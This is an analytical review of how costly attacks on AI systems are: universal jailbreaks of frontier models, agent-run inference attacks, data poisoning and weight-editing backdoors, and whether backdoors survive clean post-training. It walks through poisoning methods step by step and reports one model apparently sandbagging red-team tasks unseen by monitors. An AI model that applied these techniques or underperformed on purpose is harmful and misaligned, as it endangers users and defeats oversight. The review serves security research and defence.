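AISI's testers needed about six hours to find a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to comply with hacking requests. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test, including longer tasks in which the model acted as an agent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A configuration problem then stopped AISI from checking OpenAI's fix, the news site Yellow reported in *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

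Six hours is close to the 2025 times for biological misuse and far longer than the 10 minutes that Davies gave for other harmful requests. OpenAI seems to have extended its stronger protection from biology to hacking, though the comparison is only suggestive because the models differ.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests for hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests leave out the classifiers that also screen conversations in the public product, so they probably understate the product's protection. But OpenAI built its fixed set of attacks to defeat earlier models, which makes those models look worse by comparison. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had kept out of training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise its training attacks.

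A persistent attacker makes more than one attempt. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, the chance of at least one success in 10 attempts would be about 59%. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 41%, that chance would be more than 99%. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may ban a user who makes many of them. In OpenAI's tests with attackers that adapt over several turns, a model passes with a budget of n attempts only if it withstands all n. Astra also improved on earlier models in these tests.

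Safeguards can also get weaker from one version to the next. In late October 2026, the biosecurity group SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with its biological classifiers switched off. The variant rarely refused one set of dangerous requests, unlike GPT-6 Astra in a similar test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) adds that OpenAI then supplied a corrected variant that refused all of those requests, and that versions with full safeguards had refused them all along. The classifiers had therefore compensated for the model's weaker refusals, and SecureBio found the problem before the November release.

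### Inference attacks without an expert

Automation has gone furthest for inference attacks, which use a model's answers to work out something its owner meant to keep private. *AttackPilot* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of language-model agents that carries out four of these attacks: membership inference, model stealing (copying the target through queries), data reconstruction (recreating training images) and attribute inference (recovering a trait, such as gender, that the service was not built to predict).

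The user describes what the target service does, how to reach it, and the format of its inputs and outputs. A controller agent decides which attacks are possible and starts a separate agent for each. Each attack agent picks a dataset similar to the target's, chooses the design of a surrogate model, sets the training parameters, runs the attack and writes a report in plain language. Wu and colleagues gave the agents working attack scripts, a stock of datasets and models, and step-by-step guidance for each decision.

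The researchers tested AttackPilot on 20 image classifiers of their own, made by combining five datasets with four model designs, and ran it five times on each. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o language model, AttackPilot completed every applicable attack in every run. A run took 17 minutes on average and cost $0.627 in language-model fees. A general agent for machine learning experiments, with the same scripts and data, completed only 26.3% of its runs.

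For comparison, a human expert ran the same types of attack with an established toolkit.

| Attack and measure | AttackPilot | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference, accuracy | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| Model stealing, accuracy of the copy | 52.0% | 49.2% |
| Attribute inference, accuracy | 72.4% | 74.8% |
| Data reconstruction, error (lower is better) | 0.0520 | 0.0513 |

The expert knew how Wu and colleagues had trained each target model and used a separate part of the same dataset, while AttackPilot had to find substitute data. But the expert kept the toolkit's default settings, because tuning them for every target would have taken too much work. AttackPilot chose its settings for each target, which probably explains why it did better at model stealing. AttackPilot's results are close to what an expert gets from a standard tool in an ordinary session, and an expert with more time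 might do considerably better.

Wu and colleagues supplied most of the missing expertise. When they split the baseline agent into several agents without adding anything else, it completed 78% of its tasks but chose datasets and settings poorly. Its stolen copy of one face classifier was 20.5% accurate, compared with 51.8% for the full system's copy. The 63-cent fee covers only the language model's text, not the computing for surrogate models or the months that specialists presumably spent on the scripts and guidance. AttackPilot therefore makes known attacks cheap to reuse, but its success gives little evidence about whether an agent could discover new ones.

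The targets were also fairly easy to attack because they returned a probability for each possible answer, which is more than many services reveal. Some also exposed an internal representation of the image. The tests did not include language models as targets or any non-expert users, although the system is meant for non-experts. Wu and colleagues intend it for owners and auditors who want to check their own services, and they plan to review each request for access to the code.

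A limit on queries slowed AttackPilot but did not stop it. Under a limit of 3,000 queries, Wu and colleagues added a step that picks the most informative ones. This step raised the stolen copy's accuracy from 34.8% to 42.0% on one dataset of faces, and by one to two percentage points on the other four datasets.

The agents need less help as language models improve. Two older open models, Mixtral and Llama 3.1, invented actions that did not exist and got stuck repeating themselves. Two newer models did better: o3-mini succeeded in all 20 cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 18. All four models are old by late 2026 standards.

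### Automated attacks on guarded models

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI measured how far a toolkit can replace expertise in attacking chatbots with safeguards. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. A program combined them at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Timm and colleagues called a candidate universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

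| Model | Random candidates that were universal | Expert's candidates that were universal | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | None | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Against Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random candidates worked, compared with about three in four of the expert's. But this expertise saves an attacker little money, because the unskilled search costs only $58. Against the two strongest models, the expert's candidates failed as completely as the random ones. The choice of model therefore mattered much more than the attacker's expertise. Timm and colleagues also found that the expert mostly did better in areas where random search had already succeeded, rather than finding new kinds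 of weakness.

These prices assume that the attacker already has the toolkit. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says they measure how hard an attack is to find, rather than its market price. The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, since no successes in 1,000 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about three in 1,000. The tests also left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the most robust models. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, GPT-5.6 Sol does have at least one universal jailbreak for getting help with cyberattacks.

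In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, although specialists developed it. Agents that run on low-cost models are much easier to break. In a benchmark reported by gentic.news, a secondary source, it cost an automated attacker between $0.52 and $10.21 to break each of six such models working as agents.

The clearest evidence that AI can replace an attacker's expertise comes from conventional hacking. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in five hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of computing, according to The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra raises cyberattack fears after breaking UK security test* (2026). This matters for machine learning because an attacker inside a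 company's network may be able to reach its training data or model files.

AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking for this test. A non-expert who wants the same help from the public version first has to jailbreak it, which takes experts hours. The alternative is a weaker model with poor safeguards or open weights. In late 2025 AISI estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to eight months, so this protection is temporary.

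Defenders also use AI attackers, and they don't have to jailbreak them. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. On tests of prompt injection through web pages and other outside content, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21% with GPT-6 Astra. However, Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI found the model had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks, including attacks on other models, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed this. If AI attackers often underperform like this, tests that use them make models look safer than they are.

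### Do the two trends conflict?

These findings mostly concern different attackers and targets. The rise in expert hours applies to hosted chatbots from a few companies that have invested heavily in safeguards, and to the kinds of request those companies worry about most. AttackPilot attacks small classifiers with no comparable protection. Better chatbot safeguards don't protect a hospital's online image classifier, which now takes less effort to attack.

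A non-expert who wants dangerous instructions can choose which model to attack, and in July 2026 that choice could change the cost from $58 to more than $14,000. Better safeguards on the strongest model help against this person only to the extent that weaker models are less useful. Someone who wants to copy a particular company's model, or learn who is in its training data, must attack that company's service, so the effort depends on what the service reveals and how many queries it allows.

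The trends would conflict directly if non-experts could use AI to discover new attacks on well-guarded models as easily as AttackPilot reuses old ones. Experts can automate part of this work with AISI's technique. The public evidence that novices could do the same is still weak, though most of it comes from models older than GPT-6.2 Astra.

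## How much data, money and access does poisoning take?

To poison somebody else's model, an attacker has to make corrupted examples and get them into data or models that the victim will use. Simple poison for language models takes very little skill to make. How hard it is to place depends on how the victim collects and filters data, and most experiments skip that step because the researchers add the poison to their own training sets.

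### Making the poison

A language model learns to continue text, so an attacker can poison it by writing examples of the behaviour they want. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, took the openings of ordinary documents and appended a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. A model that trains on enough such documents produces gibberish whenever the phrase appears in its input. An attacker needs no mathematics, surrogate model or knowledge of the target's design to write these documents.

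Image poisoning can be just as crude if the attacker controls the labels, but a person checking the data may notice an otter labelled as a dog. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) addresses a harder task, which is to make a model misclassify one chosen image, the target, without altering that image or mislabelling any training data. The paper's example is a luggage scanner that learns to pass one particular bag as safe.

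Their method, gradient matching, relies on the fact that training moves a model's weights in the direction that reduces its error on each batch of examples. Training on the target with the wrong label would move the weights the way the attacker wants. The attacker can't add that example, so they alter other images until training on them moves the weights in nearly the same direction:

1. Take an already trained model as a surrogate and keep its weights, θ, fixed.
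2. Calculate the gradient of the loss on the target with the wrong label. Call this gradient gₜ. It has one number per weight, unlike the gradient in an evasion attack, which has one number per input feature.
3. Choose a small set of training images that really do belong to the wrong class, such as pictures of dogs.
4. Add up the gradients of the loss on these images with their correct labels. Call the sum gₚ.
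5. Adjust the pixels, within a limit ε, to reduce B = 1 − (gₜ · gₚ) / (‖gₜ‖ × ‖gₚ‖).

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. When the victim then trains a new model on the altered images, each training step that improves the model's answers on the dogs also makes the model a little more likely to call the otter a dog.

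Training the two-feature spam filter adjusts three numbers, the weights 3 and −2 and the constant −0.5. For any message labelled as wanted, the gradient is a positive multiple of (x₁, x₂, 1). Suppose the spammer wants the message at (0.6, 0.4) to get through unaltered after the next training step. A genuine newsletter at (0.1, 0.9), correctly labelled as wanted, has a gradient whose cosine similarity with the spam's is 0.85. If the spammer edits the newsletter to (0.22, 0.78), the similarity rises to 0.91, and a training step on the edited newsletter lowers the spam's score about 1.7 times as much as a step on the original would.

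Matching the gradients in a filter this simple means making the newsletter more like the spam. But in a deep network, small changes to many pixels can greatly change the direction of the gradient, so the altered images still look like dogs.

Geiping and colleagues prove that if the two gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, ordinary training also reduces the attacker's loss. But the attacker aligns them only for the surrogate's weights, while the victim's weights start at different values and change throughout training. In their experiments, the average alignment still stayed positive.

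Poisoning takes little computing. Geiping and colleagues poisoned ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million photographs, in less than four hours on a graphics processor. They calculate that an earlier method would have taken more than 500 days. They altered 0.05% of the images, or about 640, changing pixel brightness by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. New models trained on the altered collection misclassified the target image 80% of the time.

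The method works less well when the attacker guesses wrongly about the victim's model or training. On a benchmark of small images, poison made with one ResNet-18 surrogate succeeded against 45% of ResNet-18 models, 36% of MobileNet-V2 models and 8% of VGG11 models. Using six surrogates that covered all three designs raised the VGG11 figure to 35%. In another test, success fell from 100% to 32.5% when the victim randomly shifted and flipped images during training, as most developers do, and recovered to about 91% when the attacker allowed for this in advance. Against Google's commercial AutoML service, whose design the attacker could not see, the poison made the wrong label the model's first choice in one run out of five.

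Gradient matching takes all this effort to change the model's answer for a single image chosen in advance. A text backdoor takes less skill to make and works on any prompt that contains the trigger, although someone has to supply the trigger later. Gradient matching makes more sense where people inspect the data, because the altered images have correct labels, and Geiping and colleagues found that filters for unusual examples detected them little better than chance.

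### A fixed number of documents

To find out how much poison larger models need, Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

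The measure of success was perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. If perplexity rises by 50 after the trigger, the text is noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 for every size of model and training set tested. The attack failed with 100 documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Their share of the training set is that total divided by the size of the set. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share, such as 0.1%, and the last column shows how many documents that share would require.

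| Model's weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | About 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 154,800 |

The success of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. If a fixed share were needed, poisoning the largest model would take about 22 times as many documents as poisoning the smallest. At an assumed $1 per document, a 0.1% share would cost the attacker about $7,100 for the smallest model and $154,800 for the largest, while a fixed count of 250 documents would cost $250 for either. A developer who doubles the training data therefore gets no extra protection from dilution, and may be taking in twice as many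 sources that an attacker can reach.

Larger models learn from fewer examples, and Souly and colleagues suggest that this offsets the dilution of poisoned documents by clean ones. Ordinary text also almost never contains the trigger, so training on clean documents probably does little to undo the effect of the poisoned ones.

The number 250 is not a general threshold, though. In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. But when they packed many poisoned examples into the same batch (the group of examples used for each update of the weights), the attack needed more of them. They suspect that the weights have to be updated on poisoned data a certain number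 of separate times for the attack to work. This helps an attacker whose documents end up scattered at random through the training data, because the attacker doesn't have to arrange how they are spread out.

Poisoning during fine-tuning takes even fewer examples. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The share needed fell from 5–9% to less than 0.1% as the dataset grew. With a dataset of 1,000, the number needed ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. The model's owner normally chooses this rate.

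A more dangerous backdoor followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. One version, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger and refused all those without it. It refused 93% of requests that ended in a similar but wrong phrase, so a tester who came close to the trigger would usually have missed the backdoor.

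These results are strong evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, but only for simple behaviours such as producing gibberish or switching language, which are easy to measure and do little damage. Souly and colleagues planted the harmful-request backdoor only during fine-tuning, and they leave open whether subtler behaviour, such as an agent that misbehaves in one particular situation, takes more examples. They also did not show that a pretraining backdoor survives realistic post-training. Their largest model is small by the standards of 2026, and their experiments stop far short of a training set of 10 trillion tokens, of which 250 documents would be about 0.000004%.

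### Posting poison on the public web

Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, points out that anyone can publish text online that might end up in a model's training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues worked out how an attacker could ensure that their text is included.

Many image datasets were then lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloaded the pictures separately. Some of the domains had expired, and anyone who bought one could choose which pictures later users downloaded from it. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 images.

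That price is for the cheapest images, but an attack needs images with suitable captions. For their test, Carlini and colleagues picked such images from domains that would have cost up to $1,000 in total, and replaced 1,000 of them, or 0.00025% of the data, in a private copy of the dataset. The resulting model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a second version of the test, an image safety filter wrongly flagged a chosen picture more than 90% of the time.

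The attack works only if people keep downloading the dataset after the attacker has bought the domains and don't compare the files with the originals. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the domains, served no images from them, and recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs of an earlier attack and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator showing adverts.

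Attackers could also poison training sets through Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but training sets use periodic snapshots of the site, which followed a predictable schedule. An edit made just before a snapshot could therefore stay in it permanently, even after volunteers removed it from the live page. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from this work that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical training set for language models. That is far more text than an attacker would need to plant 250 documents.

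Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the ten datasets, and the maintainers of six added checks that detect changed files. Three datasets that other groups released later had no such checks.

### Getting past the filters

Both methods depend on knowing in advance which pages a dataset will use. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, considered an attacker who doesn't know this and instead posts comments automatically on many websites, as propaganda campaigns do. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and replaced the comments in their own copies with poisoned ones. They then ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, a newer version of Dolma.

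| Step | Share of pages that pass it |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

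Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who skipped such pages would have to post about 6,300 comments, which is 250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055), where 0.055 is the combined pass rate of the three filters. The attacker would also need pages that accept comments from strangers, and in a larger sample, only about 23% of the pages with comments had forms that anyone could use without an account. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so their estimate also doesn't account for spam filters and moderators.

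The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues were also very different from the comments. They averaged 1,680 tokens and contained long stretches of gibberish, while the comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, and were fluent questions and answers. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would plant a backdoor, or that pages of gibberish would pass the quality filter as often as fluent text does.

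Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data that included fluent comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the models preferred the favoured company. In the largest model, poison that made up 0.001% of the training tokens raised that rate from 52.5% to 63.7%. The attack needs no trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to return to activate it.

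Their results also fit the idea of a fixed count, although they report only shares. The tokens can be worked out from the size of each training set, which was about 40 tokens per weight:

| Model's weights | Share of poison | Poisoned tokens | Rise in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
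| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

Similar amounts of poison had similar effects in models of very different sizes, even though the poison made up a ten times smaller share of the larger model's training data. This extends Souly and colleagues' finding from gibberish to opinions, at least for three pairs of companies and fairly small models.

Changing opinions through comments takes many more documents because comments are short. For the model with 1.3 billion weights, 0.001% of the training data was 520,000 tokens, not much more than the 420,000 tokens in 250 gibberish documents. But supplying those tokens would take roughly 10,000 comments in the final training set. By the same arithmetic as before, the attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments on pages that accept them. Instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, then reduced the rise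 in preference from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3.

Filtering also affects some poisons much more than others. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues did this, only 1.2% of the gibberish poisons survived, while the trigger for a jailbreak backdoor survived in 6.7% of documents and claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore stop most attacks of the kind that needed only 250 documents, but would let most propaganda through.

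Online adverts were useless for poisoning, although they also put an outsider's words on other people's pages. They load separately from the page, and their text never reached the crawler's plain-text output.

These estimates depend on one public set of filters, and the large AI companies may filter more strictly or collect different pages. Graf and colleagues think that developers who publish their data and tools could be easier to target, because an attacker can rehearse against the same filters. In their own test, however, they had a language model revise its comments over several rounds using the filters' results, and the survival rate did not rise significantly. They also expect languages with less text online to be more exposed, because an attacker can supply a larger share of the available text.

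### Supplying the dataset or the model

An attacker can avoid web filters by publishing a poisoned fine-tuning dataset or a model that already contains the backdoor. Nearly half of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues said they fine-tune third-party models, so there are many potential victims. Souly and colleagues also mention outside contractors, who often write fine-tuning data for AI companies, and note that researchers have studied this route less than the public web.

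In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and an advocate for the security company Semgrep (TechNews, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026), tested how much it costs to poison an open-weight model. She spent less than $100 and about an hour, according to Priyadarshini's *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026). She used ten training examples, and the backdoor let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's computer, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats*, which cites The Register.

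These are press figures for a single demonstration, but a similar test makes them believable. One person at the security company AISLE built coding models that behaved normally until a user asked them to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Every change the models then made to the kernel contained malicious code. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports that training each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics processor.

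Ten examples is well below the 50 to 90 that GPT-3.5 Turbo needed, and differences in access may explain part of the gap. Someone who trains the model can choose the learning rate, repeat the examples and test the result before publishing it, while an attacker who slips examples into someone else's dataset can do none of this.

Attackers may be able to plant a backdoor without poisoning any data. Researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook universities asked two AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, to plant backdoors in five open-weight models that read images and text, including some that moderate online content. The agents edited the weights directly, without any training, for less than $30 per backdoor. They changed as little as 0.0003% of the weights, and the success rate reached 100% in some cases (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights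 Directly*). Microsoft researchers also made a backdoor by altering a handful of neurons in a language model, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*. These attacks are model tampering rather than data poisoning, so inspecting the training data would not reveal them.

The damage from poisoning depends on what the model can do. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's account of attacks on coding agents, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution. A chatbot with the same backdoor could only print malicious code, while an agent may also have permission to run it.

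None of these prices includes the cost of getting people to use the model, and a backdoor does no harm until they do. The attacker has to build a reputation, imitate a trusted publisher or break into a publisher's account, and each of these could take much longer than an hour. The victim must also use the model in a way that sets off the trigger. AISLE's choice of the Linux kernel makes this likely for one group of programmers and very unlikely for everyone else.

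Buyers can make the attacker's task harder by checking where a model came from. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues for verified records of a model's origins, reproducible training, and seals that reveal tampering. A seal would expose changes made to a file after its release, but it offers no protection if the original developer planted a backdoor or unknowingly trained on poisoned data. In those cases somebody has to examine the model itself, and a backdoored model looks normal in most tests. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner that could check large numbers of open-weight models.

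## Does later clean training remove a planted backdoor?

Developers mostly post-train on data they have checked, and this clean training might weaken a backdoor they don't know about. In 2026 one research group found that its backdoor survived three stages of clean training, while another found that a single stage nearly eliminated its backdoor. The two groups planted different behaviours in different ways, which probably explains most of the disagreement.

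Post-training often has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely.

### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

Suppose the spam filter has a third feature, x₃, which is 1 if a message contains a trigger phrase and 0 if it doesn't. Poisoning has given this feature a weight of −4:

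s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 4x₃ − 0.5.

The spam message at (0.6, 0.4) scores 0.5 without the phrase, so the filter blocks it. With the phrase, it scores −3.5 and gets through. A training step changes each weight in proportion to the value of its feature. Clean mail never contains the phrase, so the phrase's feature, x₃, is always 0, and training on a million clean messages would leave its weight at −4.

A neural network has no separate weight for the trigger. The backdoor shares weights with everything else the model does, so clean training disturbs it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analysed a single step of clean training to see when this weakens the backdoor. Let L be the loss on backdoor examples, which is low when the backdoor works well. Let g_b be the gradient of that loss, g_c the gradient of the loss on clean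 data, and η the learning rate. After one clean step,

L(after) ≈ L(before) − η (g_b · g_c).

If the two gradients are at right angles, a clean training step leaves the backdoor unchanged. If they point in opposing directions, the step raises L and weakens the backdoor. If they point in roughly the same direction, it strengthens the backdoor.

Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the model sent a file of passwords to the attacker. The attack success rate was initially 100%. Clean fine-tuning on coding tasks cut it to 8%, 20% and 7%, respectively, and reinforcement learning then left it at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so a one-point change represents a single case.

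An attacker who controls the model before its release can make the backdoor more likely to survive later clean training. Without seeing the developer's data, Zhan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model further on similar data of their own, to strengthen the backdoor and bring its gradient closer to that of clean coding data. The backdoor's success rate was then 74% after the developer's fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, and the model solved as many benchmark tasks as the one with the ordinary backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes an attack with the same aim, in which the attacker chooses a trigger whose gradients match those of clean tasks.

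Continued pretraining on clean text also weakens backdoors slowly. When Souly and colleagues tested this on their language-switching backdoor, the rate varied with how they had mixed the poisoned data into the training batches.

### Early evidence

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) made the problem widely known. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into language models, including one that made a model write insecure code, and then applied standard safety training. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour more effectively.

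Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that an outsider would rarely have that kind of access, so they poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then applied clean fine-tuning and preference training.

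Three of Zhang and colleagues' four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, another made it repeat its private instructions, and the third made it favour certain products or false facts without any trigger. The fourth was a jailbreak backdoor, which safety training seemed to overwrite, although the trigger still often made the model's answers incoherent. The researchers suspect that their models were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer, so a stronger model might have kept this backdoor.

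### A backdoor that survived

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in command-line agents, which carry out a user's request by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's web address and run it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time without changing the model.

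They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. That is about 500,000 short documents, judging by their figures for smaller amounts of poison. They then trained the models only on clean data, with fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

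The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. The ordinary-string trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily occur on that company's computers without the attacker doing anything. The rare-string trigger was a row of ten unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads.

They also tried two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. Declarations stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a software change note mentioning that a certain path now runs the command. The table gives the results for declarations after all the clean training.

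| Model's weights | Ordinary string, at least one hit in 32 tries | Ordinary string, single try | Rare string, at least one hit in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Each figure is an average of three training runs, which often differed widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average was 51.9%, but individual runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Results for the 4-billion-parameter model varied less, from 87.9% to 96.7%.

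Demonstrations hardly worked. In the 4-billion-parameter model, they reached 3.2% with the ordinary string and 0.0% with the rare one, even with 32 tries. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches the model a way of responding, which later conversations can overwrite, while a declaration teaches it a false claim as fact. Clean training would then show the model how to use commands without correcting the false claim. This seems plausible, though they didn't test it directly.

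Preference training and reinforcement learning barely affected the strongest backdoor. With 32 tries, the 4-billion-parameter model's rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The experiment doesn't show how much of the backdoor fine-tuning erased. The rate before fine-tuning was only 30.2%, because the model had not yet learned the chat format that the test used.

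The controls show that the poison caused the behaviour. Models trained without poison never produced the malicious command. Poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of command-line requests, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of tries on the rare-string tasks when the trigger was removed.

Some of the ordinary string's advantage may come from test requests that already call for a command of this kind. The ordinary-string tests consisted of setup jobs, and one published example explicitly asks the agent to use a remote setup script, while the rare-string tests left out downloads and installations. A useful control would be to give poisoned models the same setup jobs with another company's name in the path, but Hu and colleagues don't report this test.

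### What "one hit in 32 tries" means

Hu and colleagues ran each test prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the malicious command appeared at least once. If every try has the same chance p of success, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)³².

If a backdoor works on 8% of tries, or about once in 12, the chance that it works at least once in 32 independent tries is 1 − 0.92³², or about 93%. A score of 92.7% could therefore come from a backdoor that works this rarely.

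The 4-billion model's backdoor is much stronger than that and works in 50.9% of single tries. If that chance were the same for every prompt, the formula would give almost exactly 100%, but the measured figure is 92.7%. It is lower because some prompts set off the backdoor nearly every time and others almost never, and repeating a prompt that never works doesn't help. In an extreme case, where half the prompts always work and half never do, the rate would be 50% for both one try and 32.

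The gap is larger for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The formula gives 97.5% for a single-try rate of 10.9%, but the measured rate was 51.9%. Differences between the three training runs add to this gap.

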